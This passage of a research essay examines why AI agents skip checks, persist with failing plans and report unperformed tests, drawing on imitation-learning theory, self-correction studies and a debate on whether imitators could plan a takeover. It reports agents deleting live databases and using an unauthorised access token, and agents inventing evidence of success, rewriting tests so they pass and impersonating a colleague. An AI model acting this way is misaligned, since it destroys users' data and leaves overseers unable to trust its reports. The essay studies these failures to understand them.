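*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirmed that some tasks show this quadratic growth and proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the imitator reached, and training continues on those answers. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This u is small when someone can quickly undo the mistake, but large when the agent has deleted the only good copy of the customer records, however skilled the expert is.

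A finished plan is a poor source of such corrections. It shows step five following a successful step four but seldom explains what to do if step four fails. Forum threads provide some of that missing guidance.

#### Later versions of the result

For more than a decade, the quadratic result made plain imitation look unreliable for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the problem came from how earlier analyses measured error. They analysed the logarithmic loss, which language models minimise in pretraining. Summing −log p over the steps gives −log of the probability of the whole sequence, so minimising this loss fits entire sequences and not just isolated steps.

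They proved that, with this loss, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. The result requires that the total reward stays within a fixed range, that the family of possible models is not too complex, and that one of those models matches the expert exactly. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator fell no further short of the expert on longer tasks. Simplified experiments with text generation gave broadly similar but less tidy results.

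Requiring some model to match the expert exactly is a strong assumption. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the true distribution of sequences, next-token prediction can settle on a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε²H, up to its maximum, where H is the sequence length. They showed that every method that adds up losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

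The requirement fails when the expert relied on facts the document leaves out. The engineer's decision depended on a phone call, so no model that sees only the document can match it, whatever its size. Swamy and colleagues treat missing information as one way a model can fail to match the expert, and Ortega and colleagues note that no amount of data removes the resulting bias. The encouraging theorem from Foster and colleagues therefore applies to tasks where the imitator can see what the expert saw. Writing a convincing migration plan may be such a task, but carrying one out at a particular company often isn't.

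#### What happens in practice

In the simplest model of a long task, each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody corrects errors. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ, which falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make far longer tasks possible, which is partly why agents have progressed so quickly.

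In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) started from this formula and tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them which word to look up on each turn, and asked them to keep a running total. The models had the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so only the execution could go wrong. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

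The suggested explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled history with more errors, much as the slot-machine player takes past choices as a guide to what comes next. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but the reasoning models of 2025 were largely immune, so post-training seems able to remove this fault.

Results on realistic tasks are mixed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. Independent errors would predict 33% (0.758⁴) on the longer tasks, so the result is consistent with one mistake making later ones more likely. But the average success rate of all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5% over the same range, where the same rough calculation gives 34%, and the best three models stayed at 79% or above on the longest tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey,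 concludes that independent errors are a useful baseline but not an established law. It describes a pattern in which long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and nobody can yet predict which.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a failed run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to get a file location from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They also had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 other failures in detail. The original error typically appeared about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the failures, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

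These figures cover only failed runs, so they leave out cases where an agent noticed a mistake and recovered. They also describe systems with extensive post-training, whose faults may have little to do with finished plans. Still, they suggest that agents often have contrary evidence and don't use it, and that the end of a run may show no sign of failure. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs.

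### The debate over whether imitation is safe

AI safety researchers have argued about imitation for years, though mostly out of concern about disasters larger than a lost database. Paul Christiano set out both sides in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A system that predicts what its user would do, and then does it, is attractive because it never does anything the user wouldn't do. For example, it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would.

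Christiano objects that a machine often cannot do what the human does, which makes it unclear what copying the human means. Suppose a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but needs ten seconds. Stacking them slowly never matches what the person does, while knocking the pile over every time matches it in 5% of trials. By most natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Everyone wants the robot to succeed slowly, but the person never demonstrated that.

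Planning has an equivalent of the slow success. A model that cannot phone the engineer's colleague ought to write that it has not confirmed the backup and that someone should test it before step four. Engineers who have already made the call have no reason to write that, so training on their plans makes the model more likely to write only the instruction to delete.

Christiano considered that a human might have information the machine lacks, but thought this less serious. The human's extra inputs would be "naturally absorbed into the prediction problem", because the system would predict the human's behaviour from whatever it could observe. In the backup example, those inputs are absorbed into the 95% figure, which is how the company loses its data.

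David Krueger raised a different worry in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should learn something like a planning process, though not exactly the human one. People plan over a limited period and settle for limited success, and the model might learn to plan without those limits. For an unlimited planner, almost any goal could be easier to reach with more resources and more control over people. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, and allowed that the approximation might be good enough, or that developers could choose models unlikely to develop such planning.

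The worry applies to finished plans because people often don't write down the limits they worked within. An engineer does not note that they stopped looking for savings when it was time to go home, or that it never occurred to them to take over another department's servers. But the effects of these limits are still visible in the documents. Thousands of migration plans end once the data has moved, and none includes a further step for seizing more computers.

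Cohen and Hutter (2025) emphasize this kind of evidence in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, while an advanced imitator should be a good one. In their view, anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how training towards human-like behaviour could produce behaviour so unlike a human's.

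They answer Krueger on two points. First, even very thorough human effort, such as agonising over a paper for hours, is easy to tell apart from taking over the world to make sure of success, so the examples contradict the theory that people are unlimited planners. Second, a model has to account for all of its training data, and a theory in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would be strangely complicated. If the correct theory is only a small change away from the wrong one, they expect an advanced learning system to make the change.

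This reply is strong when the imitator has learned well, but weaker for a model partway through training, which might have learned to plan before learning the human limits on planning. It is also weaker for situations far from any training example, where several theories of human behaviour may fit the data equally well.

Cohen and Hutter give a similar answer to the idea that an imitator might write itself into a story about a superintelligent AI and then act it out. A human author does not know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would describe a takeover in general terms, without a working plan. But people do know how to write a plan that destroys a company's records, and they do it by accident.

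Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction and doesn't cover ordinary harmful plans. Their argument relies on the imitator being hard to distinguish from a human. The imitator that loses data in 4.75% of cases meets that standard completely, since its documents match the engineers' in every respect. They also contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods, which they consider a serious threat because training pushes such agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. The agents that companies now use have had both kinds of training, so an argument about pure imitators covers only part of what shaped their behavior.

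## Revising and abandoning bad drafts

The engineer's first check was to reread the draft and start again. Researchers can study revision more precisely than the other unrecorded checks because they can build training text from arithmetic problems and choose exactly how many mistakes and corrections it contains.

### Training text with the mistakes left in

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) began by suspecting that web articles rarely contain a wrong sentence followed immediately by its correction, because writers who notice an error "will simply delete the error line in the final article". The argument about finished plans starts from much the same suspicion.

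To test whether this matters, the researchers used a program that generates school-style word problems and their solutions. Each problem describes a network of quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each studio of a school, and a solver can compute a quantity only after computing everything it depends on. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity too early. Some models trained on flawless solutions, and others on solutions into which the program had inserted premature steps, each followed by a marker meaning "go back". All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those that trained on mistakes saw fewer problems.

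The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. On those test problems, accuracy rose from 78% after training on flawless text to 94% after training on text in which roughly half of the steps had an error inserted. The models still made few errors themselves. When the program inserted errors at a rate of 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct step was still the more likely continuation at every point.

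Models trained only on correct solutions still learned something about errors. Ye and colleagues trained a simple probe to tell from such a model's internal activity whether a quantity was ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time overall and caught about 60% of the model's own premature steps. But detecting an error seems to be a different skill from recovering from it, since accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78% to about 80% when the model could back up and try again each time the probe flagged a step.

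Ye and colleagues then tried to add the missing skill after pretraining. They took a model pretrained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned it on the mistakes and corrections with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small number of added weights. Its accuracy did not improve significantly under any of the settings they tried. Adjusting all the weights worked, but took at least as much computation as pretraining on the corrections from the start.

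This nearly shows that a model doesn't learn a check from documents that omit it. But these documents contained no corrections at all, whereas real training text does contain some, such as those on Stack Exchange. Xiang and colleagues also point out that researchers had verified results of this kind only on small models, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

### Errors in the model's own answer

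When a model leaves an error standing, it may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version of the test, a wrong solution is in the user's message and the model replies to it. In the other, the wrong solution is at the start of the model's own answer, and the model carries on from there. The difference is the blind spot:

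blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in own answer) / P(correct | error in user's message)

P is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A model that does so 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but only 28% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%.

That is about the average for the 14 open models without reasoning training, which had a blind spot of 64.5% across errors ranging from slips in trivial sums to mistakes in long solutions. Their blind spot was nearly as large (62.8%) on puzzles about logic and keeping track of objects. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

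Tsui blames the fine-tuning data and reports how often words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" occur in it. In widely used collections of ordinary example answers, the median example had none of these words, and 95% of examples had at most one. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write or grade example answers prefer polished ones, and synthetic answers reflect that preference. The damage may therefore come from finished documents in the post-training data rather than from plans on the web.

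Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from the kind of text that reasoning models write reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average. The improvement appeared on mathematical tests, even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics. But the blind spot is a ratio, so it can shrink a great deal while a model still fails often. On school maths problems, the fine-tuned model recovered from 36% of the errors in its own text and 56% of those in the user's.

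Appending "Wait" after the error, with no training, cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models can't have learned arithmetic from one word, so they must already have had the ability. But every answer in the test contained an error, so the result does not show how "Wait" would affect a correct answer.

The 64.5% figure also doesn't estimate how often models overlook their mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These percentages can't be compared with the blind spot, because its formula isn't informative when models have, by definition, corrected none of the errors in their own answers. The models had the knowledge to fix at least this share of the mistakes, but may not have known how to fix the rest. Removing a large blind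 spot for planted errors might therefore bring only a modest benefit.

### Corrections in ordinary text

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, a study by Essential AI, found that models can correct errors after pretraining alone, which suggests that web text includes more corrections than Ye and colleagues feared. The study tested 40 saved copies of OLMo-2 models on six kinds of task. In 231 of the 240 combinations of copy and task, the model recovered from at least one error that the researchers had planted. One copy had processed only 198 billion tokens, a small fraction of its eventual training, when it wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and changed its answer.

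The models had more trouble with their own errors. In 154 of the 240 combinations, they recovered from at least one. This measure is lenient because one success is enough, and the prompts ended with "Wait,", which helps. But the questions were hard, since the test used only those that every saved copy of a given size had got wrong. With more pretraining, the models pointed out their own errors much more often, though their success at fixing them improved less consistently. Ye and colleagues also found that detection came before correction. Essential AI was surprised to see so much of this in models that had learned from ordinary web pages.

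In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text. Backtracking, which they define as explicitly giving up an approach after detecting an error, appeared infrequently, and so did verification of intermediate results. Backtracking may well be even rarer in migration plans than in text about mathematics, where people publish worked solutions and argue about them. But training collections are very large, so they may still contain many examples of it.

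Models that have only had pretraining also differ in how much they backtrack. Gandhi and colleagues compared two of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game initially. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. This seems to be because Qwen already backtracked and verified its work before the reinforcement learning, while Llama hardly did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little backtracking, so size alone doesn't make a model backtrack.

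Llama caught up with Qwen after researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that included backtracking. It did just as well when all the examples reached the wrong answer, as long as they showed the right habits. Filler text of the same length didn't help.

Gandhi and colleagues then changed the pretraining text. They sorted OpenWebMath documents into one set that showed the four habits they were studying, including backtracking and verification, and another that showed almost none of them. They further pretrained one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the first set and another copy on the same amount of the second. After reinforcement learning, the first copy matched Qwen, and the second improved little. This is nearly the comparison needed to test the argument about finished plans. However, a language model had rewritten all the documents as questions, thoughts and answers, with instructions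 to put the habits into the first set, so the original web pages might have had a weaker effect.

### A skill that later training activates or leaves idle

These findings make sense if web text contains enough examples of correction to teach a model the skill, but too few to make it use the skill habitually. A model that imitates its training text writes "wait, that's wrong" about as often as people do in similar documents, and people seldom write it in the middle of a finished solution. That would explain why one pretrained model reflected on its own work unprompted in only 0.6% of cases. The model rarely uses the skill until something brings it out, such as an error in a user's message, the word "Wait", or further training.

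The two LoRA experiments suggest the same conclusion. Tsui got a large effect from a few thousand examples, while Ye and colleagues got none from much longer training. Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of web text, whereas the models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned had not been trained on any corrections beforehand. That difference may explain the results, but the experiments also differed in model size, task, and measure of success.

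*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence from inside the models. The study extracted a pattern of internal activity from a model that had only had pretraining. Adding the pattern to the activity of a reasoning model derived from that model made the reasoning model backtrack, but adding it to the original model did not have this effect. Pretraining had apparently produced the signal, and the later training had connected it to backtracking.

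Reasoning models have closed most of the gap on tests with planted errors. The table gives Tsui's figures for how often a model reached the right answer after an error in its own text.

| Ordinary model and reasoning counterpart | Ordinary | Ordinary, with "Wait" added | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 and phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
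| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off and on | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Each Qwen3 row compares the same model with reasoning turned on and off, so differences in pretraining text cannot explain the jump from 4.5% to 89.4%. On two of the three test sets, one reasoning model with 70 billion parameters even did slightly better with errors in its own text than with errors in the user's.

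Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* that reasoning models also have little left to gain from instructions to check their work. They tested several methods that make a model review its first answer, using about 100 questions from each of several sets. Most of the methods helped ordinary models, in some cases a lot. But one method, Reflexion, lowered average accuracy on school maths from 86.5% to 67.6% when the models had to rely on their own judgement, and raised it to 89.9% when they could use outside tools. Weaker models without tools tended to get stuck on wrong answers. The quality of a revision depends on the information behind it, which matters more for plans than for maths problems.

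### From a wrong sum to a bad plan

In nearly all of these experiments, a careful reader could find the error from the text alone. Some faults in plans are also visible in the text. For example, a plan that wipes the old machine before anyone has confirmed the copy is visibly unsafe, and a reasoning model that rereads it should have a good chance of noticing. But rereading the plan would not reveal the old dates that the new database rejects, because they are not in it.

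Giving up a plan is also a bigger revision than going back one step in a sum, which takes a line of text. The agent has to discard most of its work so far and weigh one piece of bad news against pages of its own text that assume the plan is sound.

Some experiments that Xiang and colleagues review come closer to the engineer's decision to start again. Researchers trained two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, to stop partway through an unsafe answer and start over. Fine-tuning on such examples made the models safer than fine-tuning on safe answers alone, but the effect looked weak until reinforcement learning strengthened it. The models learned to discard a whole draft for safety reasons, but the danger was in the draft's wording, and they did not have to find out that a plan was failing in practice.

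### What agents do when a plan fails

The most detailed figures come from coding. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by agents working at the command line, of which 1,184 failed. A typical failed run lasted 27 steps, and the decisive error came at about step 7. Annotators also marked the point after which the agent never recovered, and recorded what it mainly did afterward.

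| What the agent mainly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Ran checks that could no longer help | 28% | 15% |
| Claimed success on invented evidence | 15% | 13% |

So 82% carried on. In one run, an agent that had to create a shared directory got an error because the program sudo was missing. It wrongly concluded that it lacked permission, built the directory in the wrong place, set up the access rules there, and verified them. Each step made sense given that diagnosis, which the agent never revisited.

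The 82% covers only failed runs, and the annotators identified the point of no return in hindsight, so it is not the probability that an agent persists with a bad plan. It excludes the runs that went wrong somewhere and recovered, which made up 71% of the 610 successful runs, or about 430. Warning signs were visible about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one of them before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The annotators knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced these judgements, but the gap is large.

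*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) associates success with abandoning unproductive searches, among other factors. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents mostly keep to a fixed strategy however hard the task is.

#### Tasks that cannot succeed

Persistence is easier to judge when researchers know beforehand that a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 such tasks by removing the tools that every successful run had used. They told nine models to decide first whether each task was feasible, and to stop if the necessary tools were missing. The share of cases in which a model went ahead anyway ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (a small Qwen model). In a spot check, people confirmed that about 94% of the sampled tasks were impossible.

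A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so success on the solvable versions matters too. GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of those and the most successful model 59.6%, which suggests GPT-5.5's caution did not reduce its success much. Turning on reasoning lowered the share of hopeless attempts, and dividing the work between a planning model and an executing model lowered the average from 54.6% to 17.5%.

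*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four models on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. The researchers warned the models that some tasks might be impossible, but the models seldom recognised the impossible ones, so they used up resources on them. The most expensive strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents had the opposite problem. They made some progress on a workable route, drifted away from it, and often failed to return even though they had already found the tools they needed.

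#### Evidence that changes nothing

An agent can only abandon a plan for good reasons if evidence affects its conclusions. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests whether it does. Agents answered questions about scientific data with the evidence intact, with the evidence for the correct answer removed, and with that evidence reversed. Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit for the original answer after the researchers removed the evidence for it. The agents often noted that the evidence was missing but gave the same answer anyway. They also often kept the original answer when the evidence was reversed. A scientist might have good reason to distrust data that contradict established biology, but in most of the runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict.

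Each version was a separate run, so these agents had no earlier answer of their own to defend. They seem to have relied on what they expected the data to show. An agent that expects a backup to work might likewise rely on that expectation even after a restore fails.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found the pattern on a larger scale, in more than 25,000 runs by three models across eight scientific domains. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs analysed, never updated a belief in 71%, and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs. The 26% is a share of all the runs analysed, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it understates how often agents revise a belief when evidence refutes it. Still, agents ignored evidence in 60% of runs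 even on tasks designed around forming and testing hypotheses.

Agents can also avoid abandoning a plan by lowering the goal. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reviews 64 runs in which agents attempted open research problems. Some agents accepted results despite contrary evidence. Others, without permission, ran fewer experiments than required or substituted an easier comparison.

#### Plans dropped for no good reason

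Agents do not always stick to their plans. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that even strong models such as Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans in over half of cases when investigating faults in computer systems. They forgot steps, decided too early that they had found the cause, or skipped steps that new evidence had made pointless without removing them from the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that only 22% to 45% of runs kept the structure of the agent's announced plan. Software that enforced this structure raised success from 48% to 92% in a simulated household and from 36% to 44% on a set of real programming problems.

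An agent can therefore depart from a plan without revising it. Rereading was useful because the engineer rejected a dangerous draft and would have kept a safe one. An agent that drops good and bad plans at the same rate is no safer for doing so.

### Whether models persist for human reasons

People are not reliable at this check either. Psychologists have long studied escalation of commitment, people's tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. Researchers have found it in projects such as the Sydney Opera House and Denver International Airport. People don't abandon every bad draft, so training text presumably also contains many plans that their writers should have given up.

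Although language models imitate people, on their own they apparently don't inherit the tendency to continue a failing project because of past spending. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B descriptions of projects with poor prospects, with and without a sentence about the money already spent. That sentence makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue, but it made essentially no difference to the model in any of twelve conditions. However, the descriptions did state outright that stopping would be more cost-effective.

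Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated a classic experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model chose one of two company divisions to invest in, learned how the division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two. It gave its original choice an average of $14.41 million if the division had done well and $4.65 million if it had done badly. People tend to do the reverse, putting more money into their own first choice when it has done badly.

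The result changed when the model deliberated with another copy of itself or was given a personal history. When two copies deliberated as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In another experiment, the prompt described an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades, owned stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. Playing this executive, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. It may just have been playing the character well, as one would expect of an imitator. Barkett and colleagues applied all the pressures at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

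Coding agents' prompts don't usually include personal circumstances such as a divorce, so sunk costs are an unlikely explanation for most of their persistence. Zhao and colleagues traced 57.9% of decisive errors to information the agent had but ignored, forgot or misread. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was an assumption the agent never verified. This evidence suggests that agents carry on more often because they have misunderstood the situation than because of sunk costs.

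Some of these faults are becoming less common. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), older models such as GPT-4o and o3 got stuck in loops or stopped too early more often than newer ones. Zhao and colleagues also studied runs from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. However, the studies from October 2026 show that the problem persists.

Post-training could partly explain why agents persist with bad plans. Cheng and colleagues note that current evaluations mainly reward agents for persisting and completing tasks, and reinforcement learning on similar tasks would encourage the same behaviour. Finished plans in the training text could also contribute, since they rarely include criteria for giving up. The agent studies cannot separate these causes, because all used post-trained agents and none varied the pretraining text. Gandhi and colleagues did vary it, but for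 number puzzles. A similar experiment with plans would have to include some that people started and then abandoned.

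## Testing a plan, and reporting tests that were never run

The engineer found the problem with the old dates only because the dry run used a copy of the real records. A pilot can reveal facts about people in the same way. If one branch uses the new system for a week, the engineer may discover that its night staff enter orders at the hour when the copying starts. In both cases, the planner learns something that was already true but could not be learned from reading the plan.

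### What a well-studied check achieved

Surgery is an unusually well-measured case. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, and some establish facts that no textbook contains. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, patients confirm their identity, the operation and its site, someone marks the site, and the team takes a formal pause.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared 3,733 patients operated on before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 operated on afterwards. The hospitals were in eight cities, from Ifakara in Tanzania to Seattle, and the study left out heart surgery and patients under 16. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as staff taking more care because researchers were counting deaths.

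The effect nearly disappeared when a whole province adopted checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption, covering more than 215,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% decrease to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with one close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

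Differences in patients' initial risk explain little of the gap. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since most were outpatients and a fifth were having eye surgery. But among Ontario's inpatients, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%.

The difference may lie in how people used the checklist. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations in early 2013. But Urbach and colleagues note that the only later studies to match the original effect had added team training or a wider safety programme. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* attributes the benefit to better communication and awareness just before the operation, which a nurse ticking the boxes alone does not provide. *Surgical checklists* describes the published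 evaluations as overwhelmingly positive, but also reports shortfalls in how hospitals carry out the checks.

Even here, the evidence that much of the safety of human work comes from checks is mixed. The results from the eight hospitals suggest that a few minutes of checking prevented nearly half of the deaths. The Ontario results suggest that forms stating that the checking had happened, which are the part that ends up in writing, prevented few deaths or none.

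### Agents that act without testing

A model that only writes plans cannot do a dry run, but an agent often can, sometimes in seconds. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

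SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes what led up to the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a fix by itself instead of stopping to ask, and found an access token in an unrelated file. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents.

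The previous summer, Nolan (2025) reported a similar case in Fortune. An agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

Both agents produced confessions when their users questioned them. The headline of Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes the one from PocketOS, and the Replit agent wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. These statements are weak evidence about causes, though reporters made much of them. An engineer who had wiped a database might well write that they panicked, so a model that predicts human text would write it too. The admission of guessing is more useful because anyone can compare it with the log of what the agent did.

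We can't tell from two disasters how often agents do this, and engineers delete databases too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives rates from simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, took a destructive action in 2.9% of the relevant tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.0%. When the prompt also included a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for both. So the tendency seems fairly easy to reduce, at least in tests of this kind.

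Most skipped checks do less damage. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reviewed failures from the company's own daily use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) counts 886 sessions and six recurring patterns in that review. The faults included skipping verification steps that required almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' findings on unverified assumptions in command-line agents.

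#### Tests that add no facts

An agent can also run a test and learn nothing new from it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined programs that models had written for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to simulate how structures bend and break. The models tested their own programs before submitting them. Of the failed submissions, 71 (28.5%) came with a test that contained the same unvalidated assumption or error as the program. One program passed all of the model's own tests and then failed all six of the evaluators' checks. In another case, the model revised the tests but not the program. The tests then passed, but the program failed three of five checks.

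The same would happen if the engineer in the migration example did the dry run on invented customers with modern dates. The plan would pass because the person who made up the records held the same false belief as the person who wrote the plan. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a cruder version, in which coding agents in a handful of runs inserted substitute code into the tests, so passing them didn't show whether the agents had repaired the original program.

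Finished plans that omit the dry run could encourage all of this, but so could reinforcement learning. Developers usually train agents in disposable environments, where deleting the wrong thing leads at worst to a failed task, and where running a test uses up steps without always raising the score.

### Writing the sentence without doing the work

Suppose a handover note in the training text reads, "I restored last night's backup on a spare machine and the record counts match." That sentence followed an hour of work, none of which is in the text. If nine in ten careful notes contain such a sentence, a model that imitates them perfectly will write it nine times in ten, whether or not anyone has restored the backup. This is the same problem as the unmentioned phone call, except that here the document does mention the check, so a model can copy the report without doing the check.

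Inventing a test report is worse than skipping the test. If a plan never mentions the backup, a careful reader may notice and test it, but if the plan falsely says "I checked the backup", the reader has no reason to look.

The harm depends on how closely reports match the checks actually run. Suppose again that 5% of backups are broken, and that a trial restore detects nine broken backups in ten. In 1,000 migrations, the engineers test every backup and find 45 of the 50 broken ones. They write "I checked the backup" in the other 955 cases, and the backup is broken in five of those, or 0.5%. If an agent writes that sentence every time without testing anything, the backup is broken in 5% of cases, about ten times as often. If the agent tests half of the backups but reports the rest as checked too, the figure is about 2.8%, and readers can't tell from a report whether the backup was tested.

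A model trained to predict text can still learn not to report tests it never ran. An agent's commands and their output become part of the text the model works from, so it can learn to write "I checked the backup" only after a restore has succeeded. Models seldom learn this from human documents, which rarely include both a person's commands and the report on them. Records of agents at work do contain both, but developers mostly use them in post-training, where what a model learns depends on what the training rewards.

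#### The case for blaming reinforcement learning

The rival explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards answers that look verified. A grader who sees only the final answer may prefer "all tests pass" to "I haven't tested this". If the grader can't see whether the tests ran, the false claim isn't penalized, and training makes it more likely even if it was rare in the pretraining text.

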